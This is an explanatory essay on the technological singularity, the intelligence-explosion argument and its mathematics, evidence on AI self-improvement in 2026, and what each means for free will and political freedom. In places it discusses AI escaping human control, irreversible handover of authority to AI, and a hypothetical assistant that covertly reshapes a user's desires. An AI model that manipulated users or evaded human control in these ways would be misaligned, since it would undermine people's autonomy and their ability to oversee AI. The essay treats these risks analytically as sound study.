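# The Technological Singularity and Human Freedom

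## What do "singularity", "freedom" and "free will" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that humans can neither foresee nor control it. Most versions depend on superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Most also depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. People who welcome a singularity expect it to free humans from disease and poverty, and perhaps from ageing, while those who fear it expect humans to be ruled by machines or become unable to manage without them. Much of their disagreement comes from using "freedom" and "singularity" in more than one sense.

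### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero, where it has no value. Astrophysicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics stop applying. The technological sense is borrowed from what *The Prophet*, a New Republic review of a recent book on the subject, calls "the spookiest frontiers of knowledge".

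The earliest known borrowing appears in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled an undated conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function settles towards no limit, not even infinity. Ulam did not say whether either man meant it in that sense.

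That sentence does not concern thinking machines, but the statistician I. J. Good wrote about them seven years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the year 2000. He wrote that it would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit this condition. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers ends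 his quotation of Good just before it in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), which is otherwise a careful guide to these terms.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied Ulam's word to Good's idea, first in a 1983 magazine article and then at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993) remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essential change was the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, in networks that "wake up", in people closely linked to computers or in biologically improved brains. Vinge argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds would be to humans roughly what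 humans are to other animals. Vinge also reported that fiction writers who extrapolated carefully kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future", and took this as part of the evidence that people could not see past the change.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Unlike Vinge's wall, Kurzweil's singularity is a steep curve on which growth stays finite at every moment, and it will "appear to rupture the fabric of human history" only to unenhanced humans. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with machines rather than be left behind by them. The publisher's summary of the sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), defines the singularity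 as that merger, a direct connection of human brains to AI, which Kurzweil expects by 2045. The term had started 66 years earlier as a remark about the pace of history and now referred to a particular technology.

### Three claims under one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was frustrated by this drift and sorted the uses of "singularity" into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger version.

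The claim of *accelerating change* is that each advance in technology speeds up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake owner who feels safe going on holiday because lily pads cover less than one per cent of the water. The pads keep doubling, and after seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, they fill the lake. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its early years. The strong version of the claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive.

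Vinge's *event horizon* claim is that minds smarter than ours would make a future different in kind from anything humans have made. It is named after the boundary of a black hole, from beyond which no light returns. The strong version adds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, since anyone who could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would have to play as well as Deep Blue. The chess example doesn't establish absolute unpredictability, because a weak player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict, with some confidence, who will win. Similarly, we could have good reason to expect a superintelligence to achieve an aim without knowing how it would do so.

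Good's *intelligence explosion* is a claim about a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence speeds up its own improvement. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, a single improvement would yield about ten in all before the process died out, whereas at 1.1 the process would keep growing until some physical limit stopped it.

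Yudkowsky's main point was that the modest claims support one another while the strong ones conflict. A forecaster who extends today's hardware trends to 2099 assumes that the world after superintelligence is predictable, which contradicts the strong horizon claim. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over design, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of "singularity", meaning rapid change with unpredictable consequences, from a very strict sense, meaning a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He treats the intelligence explosion, with or without infinities, as the core meaning. Kurzweil's exponential curve doesn't fit the strict sense, because an exponential is finite at every date.

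These distinctions help in reading recent announcements by technology executives. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was already "past the event horizon", and that this was so far less weird than one might expect. By July 2026 he was saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk agreed, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred the phrase "the foothills of the singularity", quoted in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. He explained that the most important implication is that science as a whole will speed up (Clark, 2026,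 *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). Then in December Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

Altman's July and December remarks may be consistent, because they describe different kinds of singularity. In July Altman described a gradual transformation already under way, which is accelerating change. In December Altman described full recursive self-improvement as a button still to be pressed, which is the intelligence explosion. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, used another test, denying that the singularity had arrived because AI systems did not yet set their own goals or sustain themselves. None of Yudkowsky's three claims requires AI systems to do either. An intelligence explosion needs machines that are good at designing machines, but they could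 be following human orders throughout. Sanders notes that the term has no agreed, measurable threshold, so people who accept all the same facts can still disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

### Free will

"Freedom" is at least as hard to define. Suppose Ruth, a bookkeeper, loses her job when her hotel closes. Her AI assistant has access to her messages, her bank statements and ten years of her work history. It ranks the vacancies, writes her applications and accepts an offer from a hospital payroll office in another town. Ruth gave it permission beforehand with a single tap, and could have refused. She starts on Monday and is pleased.

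Free will is the kind of control over one's choices that most philosophers think moral responsibility requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) calls it "a significant kind of control over one's actions" and leaves open what that control involves. On some accounts, a person must have been able to do otherwise. On others, the action must come from the person in the right way, whether or not they had an alternative. A paper for the John Templeton Foundation (2020) links free will to praise and blame, because people who have it control their decisions in a way that makes it sensible to hold them responsible. By that measure, Ruth had free will when she tapped, because she understood what she was allowing and could have said no. If her family resent the move, they can fairly hold her responsible for it. Her control over the choice of this particular job is more doubtful,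 since she never considered it.

Free will matters for more than blame. An older version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also links it to personal dignity, the value people place on love and friendship, and whether people deserve credit for their achievements. If Ruth's friends congratulate her on getting the job, she may feel a little awkward about accepting the credit.

The oldest threat to free will is determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If it is true, those laws and the state of the world before Ruth's birth already settled that she would tap the screen. Compatibilism, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), is the view that she could still have free will. Compatibilists look at how the choice came about, for instance whether Ruth was thinking clearly and whether anyone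 forced her. Incompatibilists reply that a choice fixed before one's birth cannot be free in the sense that matters, but they disagree about what follows. Libertarians (the label is unrelated to politics here) hold that people have free will and that determinism must therefore be false. Hard determinists accept determinism and deny that people have free will.

Galen Strawson takes a more radical position than either camp. In *Free will*, Strawson (2011) argues that people act as they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for an action they would have to be responsible for being that way. Since nobody creates themselves from nothing, he concludes that nothing can be truly morally responsible. He grants that the experience of choosing convinces people otherwise and that no argument seems to change their minds. If Strawson is right, Ruth never had ultimate responsibility,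 so no machine can take it away from her.

### Wanting what one wants to want

Harry Frankfurt's compatibilist theory is the one that bears most directly on machines that influence desires. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of the craving is a second-order one. Frankfurt gives the word "will" a special meaning, which Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* sums up as an effective desire, the one that succeeds in producing action. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without a second-order volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving, so as to understand them better, but does not want to act on it by taking the drug.

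Frankfurt then compares three drug addicts. The first craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and sides with the desire to abstain. The craving wins anyway. This unwilling addict lacks free will, because the desire that prevails is not the one the addict wants to prevail. The second has the same craving but no view about which desires should prevail. Frankfurt calls this addict a wanton, a term he also applies to animals and very young children. The third is content with the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt argues that this willing addict takes the drug freely, because the addict endorses the desire behind the act, but that the addict's will is still not free, because the craving would have won in any case.

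Ruth could fit more than one of these descriptions. If she tapped because decisions terrify her, and she hates how much of her life that terror governs, she resembles the unwilling addict. If she thinks careers are not worth agonising over and is glad to be someone who delegates, then on Frankfurt's account she acts freely, even though the assistant and the job are the same. Frankfurt partly anticipated a remaining difficulty with this account. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, he observes that a person may also feel the lack of free will on realising that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". If an assistant had quietly arranged that match for Ruth, it would not be chance, but it would not be her own doing either.

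*Autonomy* means governing your life by your own values and reasons. It usually describes a period of someone's life, whereas free will describes a single choice. Ruth had long meant to retrain as a nurse, because she thought looking after patients mattered more than pay. The assistant ranked jobs by salary and by how long people tend to stay in them. If she lets it decide one job move after another on that basis, she may accept each suggestion freely and be responsible for doing so, while her working life follows priorities she never chose.

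### Freedom among other people

Political philosophers draw different distinctions, most of which don't concern determinism. Isaiah Berlin drew the best-known one in a 1958 lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*. *Negative freedom* is the absence of interference by others. Berlin insisted that the obstacle must come from people, so someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air is not made unfree by that inability. Ruth's negative freedom is intact because no law keeps her out of other jobs and she can resign.

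*Positive freedom* is the actual ability to direct one's life and carry out one's aims. Berlin described it as being one's own master, and later writers have stressed the means this takes, such as money, health and education. The assistant may well have increased Ruth's positive freedom by finding her a better-paid job than she would have found alone. But Berlin distrusted the idea, because rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can coerce them and call it liberation. A machine with ten years of someone's records could make that claim sound plausible.

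In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defended another conception of freedom, *non-domination*, which has roots in ancient Rome. It means not being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not that power is used, so a slave with a kind master still lacks it. Suppose the company behind the assistant can lock Ruth out of the job market whenever it likes, without notice or appeal, but has never done this to anyone. Her negative freedom is untouched because nobody has interfered with her, but she is dominated, and she may become careful about what she says of the company. To end the domination, Ruth would need a check that the company could not remove, such as a court or a rival service she could switch to, because a promise of good behaviour would leave the company's power in place.

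Transhumanists, who favour using technology to change the human condition, add *morphological freedom*, a claimed right to alter one's own body and mind or to refuse alteration. If the hospital offered its staff an implant that improved their arithmetic, Ruth would have this freedom as long as she could accept or refuse it. But if everyone else in the payroll office accepted, she could fall too far behind to keep her job, even though she still had the formal right to refuse.

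### What "the singularity threatens free will" can mean

A person who makes this complaint may have any of several fears, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

The fear may be about prediction. If a machine could predict every choice Ruth made a week in advance, her options and wishes would be the same as before. But people suspect that such predictable choices were never free, which is a form of the old dispute between compatibilists and their opponents. If they are right, Ruth already lacked freedom, and the machine only revealed it. Predictability by itself is familiar, since Ruth's friends know that she will return a lost wallet and nobody thinks she is less free because of it.

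The assistant could instead implant a desire, by praising payroll work for three years and letting the nursing courses drop down the page until Ruth sincerely regards payroll as her calling. Nobody has prevented her from choosing nursing, and she endorses the desire she acts on. Any loss is to her autonomy. Whether she has also lost free will depends on whether the origin of a desire matters or only her present attitude to it.

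Others have in mind a ruler that nobody can remove. In a handover, people deliberately transfer authority over society's direction to AI, and they may be unable to take it back. Under such a system, Ruth's wants could remain her own and she might be better paid than ever, but she would have lost non-domination, and people together would have lost the power to govern themselves. Altman's December remarks, as Sanders reports them, concern this kind of freedom. He said that governments will need to limit how far AI models surpass people in intelligence, because people may find it harder to control things they cannot understand. Such a limit might keep humanity in charge of its future, but it would not settle whether determinism is true or whether any individual's choices are free.

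Finally, people may forget how to do things. Across a society, this is called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any single decision to give it up. For Ruth, it could happen over ten years in which she never writes a job application or compares two contracts. By then her old colleagues, who might have told her about a vacancy, have assistants of their own. She is free to switch hers off whenever she likes, but she would not know how to start looking for work.

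## How is a singularity supposed to come about, and how strong is the argument?

Ruth's assistant could erode her skills and steer her career without being much cleverer than the software of 2026, but a singularity requires some process that takes machines from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Most believers rely on Good's intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than people at designing machines designs even better ones. Good opened his 1965 paper by writing that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and most of the later dispute is about whether that certainty is justified.

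A teacher in a Berkeley audience tested Good's argument with a parody, which Chalmers retells. A superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one. A teacher who is ten per cent better than a colleague does not reliably produce pupils who teach ten per cent better, and the human brain limits how good any of them can get. Good's argument has the same form, so it needs a further reason to think that designing machines differs from training teachers.

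### Three steps to superintelligence

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that sceptics would have to say which step they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. AI++ is superintelligence. The argument then has three premises:

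1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is cautious by the standards of the field. Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. *Situational defeaters* are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. *Motivational defeaters* are a lack of desire to continue, among people or machines, and active efforts to stop the process. A lack of the capacity itself is not a defeater, so if machines turned out to be unable to design better machines, the argument would be wrong.

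Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers accepted that this and other worries made the evolutionary argument secondary. Neither argument requires machines to be conscious, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. AI companies have instead used machine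 learning, which he listed as another possible route.

The premise that AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate simulation of an average brain would still have only average intelligence. Computer programs and learning algorithms, however, have usually been open to improvement.

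In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) disputes this step, arguing that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. A neural network that learns to recognise speech does not also learn to design neural networks, and he observed that human researchers had made every improvement in the underlying algorithms themselves. That was fair in 2016, but by 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the work on their successors. His distinction still holds, but the example is out of date.

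The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supposes that each machine can create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount, so that enough generations add up to superintelligence. This assumption rests on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, 49 generations produce a hundredfold gain. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

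People who doubt that intelligence is a single thing can still make the argument. They need one capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and other capacities that rise along with it. Which ones would rise is an open question. Chalmers finds it more plausible that an explosion would increase scientific ability than happiness. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reasons an explosion might not happen, but admits that the proportionality thesis raises difficult issues.

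### How fast would it be?

The speed of an explosion depends on how strongly each gain in intelligence speeds up the next. A simple equation describes the possibilities:

dI/dt = kI^p

Here, I is the level of intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, k sets the overall pace, and p is the strength of the feedback. Growth is slower than exponential when p is below 1 and exponential when p is 1. When p is above 1, I becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

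Suppose that I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year. Intelligence then begins by rising at a rate of 0.1 a year in every case, and the curves separate only later:

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The p = 1 column follows e^(0.1t), and the p = 2 column follows 1/(1 − 0.1t). At p = 2, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. At p = 1.1, the curve also becomes infinite, but only after 100 years. After ten years it has reached 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the exponential curve at p = 1. Nobody measuring real AI systems could tell those two apart, so even with a decade of good data, we might not know whether a singularity was coming.

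The size of p depends on how the difficulty of improving AI changes as AI becomes more intelligent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom models the rate of improvement as the skilled effort put into improving AI divided by *recalcitrance*, the effort each unit of improvement takes. Once machines do the work, effort rises in proportion to I. If improvement stays equally hard, p is 1. If it gets easier in proportion to the machines' intelligence, p is 2. Bostrom supports the second assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he treats as the result of roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the doublings continued only because companies spent far more on it.

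Economists have a version of the equation that includes both considerations in p. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that they start from a model in which researchers produce ideas, and then treat AI systems as the researchers. If the supply of computing power is fixed, p = 1 + λ − β. The λ (lambda) term measures how well research scales with more researchers, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The β (beta) term measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, p is 1.2 and there is a singularity. If β is 0.9 instead, p is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Ord points out that, strictly speaking, the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because the quantity that grows is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing.

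Ord's main contribution is to notice that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI companies build one system and then another. He calls the time one cycle of improvement takes the *generation time*. In the p = 2 case, if the machines improve only once a year, each time by 0.1 × I², intelligence reaches only about 6 after ten years, when the smooth curve is infinite. It passes 16,000 in year 15 and 26 million in year 16, which is extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite. With a fixed generation time there can be no mathematical singularity, however much each generation improves on the last. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period.

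Ord thinks this very unlikely. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around itself in seconds, but training a new model takes months and inventing a new way of making chips takes decades. He therefore suggests that an explosion might start at the human-driven exponential pace, speed up as machines take over the research, settle into a much faster exponential once generation times stop falling, and finally level off. This would still be alarming to live through, but Kurzweil's "steep curve" describes it better than a vertical line does.

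### Kurzweil's law and its dates

Kurzweil reaches similar conclusions from history. His *law of accelerating returns* holds that biological and technological evolution both use the products of each stage to build the next, so the pace keeps increasing. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, but another then replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Success also attracts money and talent, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Ord shows that this double exponential growth falls in the narrow range between ordinary exponential growth and a singularity. Kurzweil preferred it for that reason, remarking that "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

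His two famous dates come from extending these curves. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029. He places the singularity in 2045, when he projects that the machine intelligence produced in a single year will be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. The first date depends on computers matching the brain's estimated computing power, and the second on the same growth continuing for sixteen more years.

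Chalmers thought Kurzweil based his estimate for human-level AI on when people would be able to emulate an entire human brain, and his sense in 2010 was that most neuroscientists found such estimates overoptimistic. He also doubted forecasts that extend hardware trends, such as an early one of Yudkowsky's, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Processing power has mattered more since then than this second doubt suggests, which helps Kurzweil's case. As Walsh acknowledged, the breakthroughs of the following years came largely from bigger networks and more data, which needed more processing power. But a law of history is a weaker basis for Kurzweil's 2045 forecast than for his 2029 one, because by 2045 machines are supposed to be doing the inventing, and the record of vacuum tubes and transistors doesn't show how fast they would do it.

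### Would the gains run out?

Thorstad argues against the singularity on the grounds that growth slows down, and he thinks anyone predicting otherwise needs unusually good evidence. Ideas get harder to find because researchers pick the easy ones first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty new drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Thorstad argues that replacing researchers with machines would not bring back the easy ideas, because the difficulty is in the problem, not in the researchers. The economists' equation represents this growing difficulty as β. The drug figures show that β is above zero, which most modellers already accept, but they don't show whether it is larger than λ for AI research.

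Bottlenecks are a harder objection to answer. If nine-tenths of a job can go infinitely fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole job goes only ten times faster. Building power stations and chip factories may be part of that remaining tenth. Chips also face physical limits, since the transistors in the best ones were already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Such limits mean that an explosion must stop at some level, but that level could be just above human ability or far beyond it. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum possible intelligence.

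Thorstad's best example is a 1960 forecast by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues. They fitted a hyperbola, the p = 2 curve, to the growth of world population and found that the curve reached infinity in 2026. The feedback was real, since more people had more ideas and better ideas fed more people. But growth later slowed, and the population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. The example is a good reason not to trust a curve merely because it has fitted so far, though it can't show that AI will slow down at the same stage.

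He is less convincing when he argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors in the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million in fifty years, he writes, while performance at chess and Go improved only linearly. But researchers measure chess skill in Elo points, a logarithmic scale. As Ord explains, a steady gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because every 400 extra points multiplies those odds by ten. The same improvement in chess computers is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in odds, and nobody has shown that either is the true measure of intelligence.

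Walsh also argues that speed alone is not enough, because a dog that thought faster would still not play chess. He adds that some problems get harder faster than computers get better. If each extra item in a puzzle doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Both points are correct, but a superintelligence would not need to solve every problem. It would only need to be far better than people, who have the same trouble with the puzzle. Speeding up a mind that can already do research is also very different from speeding up a dog's. Chalmers asks us to imagine a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

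The AI researcher Marcus Hutter asked what it could mean for intelligence to explode and who would be able to see it. He thought it hard to draw the boundary between a smarter mind and one that is only faster, a difficulty that also applies to the one-second Manhattan Project. If a whole society of digital minds sped up a thousandfold, along with everything around them, nothing would have changed from the inside, and slow human observers might be unable to follow what was happening. Chalmers expects that the insiders would find something that hadn't sped up to compare themselves with, and that outsiders would at least notice the effects, if only in the form of "sudden death". He thinks we could stipulate which kinds of improvement count as intelligence, since smarter minds and merely faster ones would both matter a great deal to everyone else.

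Hutter contributed to a symposium of 26 articles on Chalmers's paper. By Chalmers's count, about four wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity, about seven wholeheartedly rejected it, and most of the rest were sympathetic. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements would approach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had stipulated improvements of at least a fixed size, which is true, but McDermott can still doubt that machines will achieve them. McDermott also argued that no method can improve for ever, and Chalmers replied that cleverer systems would find new methods. Daniel Dennett complained that any human measure of intelligence would be biased towards human concerns, and Chalmers said that an explosion in something humans care about would be important enough.

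The economist Robin Hanson had the opposite complaint, that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since human intelligence is rising anyway. Chalmers calculated that IQ gains of three points a decade would add 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ levels of ability but would be far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators examined the proportionality thesis, on which he thought his argument might largely depend, though Thorstad later did. Chalmers's main support for the thesis is that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. Thorstad points out that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries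 may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

The thesis therefore remains unproven. It is at least a claim about something measurable, and AI companies have now begun to run the experiment.

### The evidence in late 2026

AI systems write more than 75 per cent of Google's production code, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026), an overview on a Chinese technology site. But only 11.9 per cent of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) involved very little human interaction. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and its AI agents can hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic says full recursive self-improvement, with no human help, has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions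 are ready for.

More code does not necessarily mean better AI. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure AI progress at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. It observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

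This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop exists. It is also consistent with an approaching bottleneck, since eight times as much code has come with roughly twice the progress, although the two figures use different baselines. The doubling of pace could also come from a larger k with no change in p. If AI assistance makes research twice as fast and then stays equally helpful, progress follows a faster exponential. An explosion would require the assistance to become more helpful with each generation, which a single doubling cannot show.

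Smaller experiments come closer to the loop that Good had in mind. Huxiu describes a system, AIDE², that ran for eight days without human help and found seven improvements to its own software. Another, ELITE, raised its score on a programming benchmark from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. Both changed only the tools, memory and instructions around the underlying model. In a third project, Self-Rewriting, a mid-sized model edited its own weights, the numbers that training normally sets. It improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models either did not improve under the same procedure or got worse.

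Research on the costs of self-improvement found that 75 to 94 per cent of the expense went on checking whether changes had helped. Huxiu concludes that the full self-improvement loop has not yet been closed, because of obstacles in evaluation, cost, research judgement, computing power and safety.

Forecasts differ widely. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, with no runaway growth afterwards. In a survey of machine-learning researchers from the same year, cited by Thorstad, the median respondent gave an even chance of human-level AI within 40 years and a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years. Past errors have gone in both directions. The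 machine Good predicted did not arrive by 2000, and the singularity Yudkowsky once forecast did not arrive by 2021. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, which now looks too slow.

### What would count as an explosion?

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel note that Good said more about how an explosion would begin than about how far it would go. Thorstad quotes their minimum for how far it would go, a general intelligence a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Since nobody knows how to measure human intelligence on such a scale, it makes more sense to look for the mechanism.

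Huxiu offers a useful test. A change must outlast the task that prompted it, and the improved system must take part in the next round of improvement. A model that gets a better answer by thinking for longer fails the test, because the model itself doesn't change. Stronger evidence would be several generations of systems, each making larger improvements than the last, or making them at lower cost, without a matching increase in human researchers or computing power. Otherwise the acceleration might be like Moore's law, which companies kept going by spending more. The gains would also have to spread beyond programming to the other abilities that make superintelligence worth hoping for or worrying about.

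Some graphs of AI progress would be weaker evidence of a singularity than they appear. One popular measure, METR's time horizon, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can reliably complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Ord writes that an infinite time horizon would mean only that the system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Rising growth rates do not guarantee a singularity either. If a capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would be growing faster than any exponential but would still be finite on every date.

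OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates research inputs, such as the use of AI agents, from outputs, such as experiments and capability scores. That is the right distinction, but the company is measuring itself. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training a model. If those times fell from months to weeks while the improvement per generation held steady, outsiders would have a warning well before any growth curve turned vertical.

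## How could a singularity make people freer?

Advocates of the singularity start from the idea that freedom is the ability to direct one's own life. Death, illness, scarcity and compulsory work limit that ability. The advocates argue that machines far more intelligent than people could remove or reduce these limits, making people freer in the way that recovering from a long illness does. They mostly have positive freedom in mind, since illness limits what people can do but is not usually interference by other people.

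### Freedom as self-determination

An anonymous writer who uses the name Egeiros Apotheon gives the clearest definition of freedom. *The Future of Freedom* (Apotheon, 2016) defines it as the ability to choose rationally how one wants to be and then to pursue it. Slavery restricts both the choice and the pursuit, because the master denies the slave the education that would show him what he might want from another life, and would stop him from pursuing it if he found out. Apotheon counts natural obstacles to freedom as well as human ones, and calls death "the world's greatest and longest-reigning tyrant".

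Freedom in this sense comes in degrees, and it does not require determinism to be false. Someone who walks into a dark room feels an impulse to switch on the light, but can pause over the impulse and perhaps resist it. Apotheon also claims that self-determination requires the causes of a person's will to be predetermined, but this claim is stronger than necessary. A choice has to come reliably from the person's character and reasons, and that could happen in a world with some chance events. Still, advocates can use the definition without settling the dispute about free will. Even if determinism is true, a cure for blindness increases what a blind person can decide to do.

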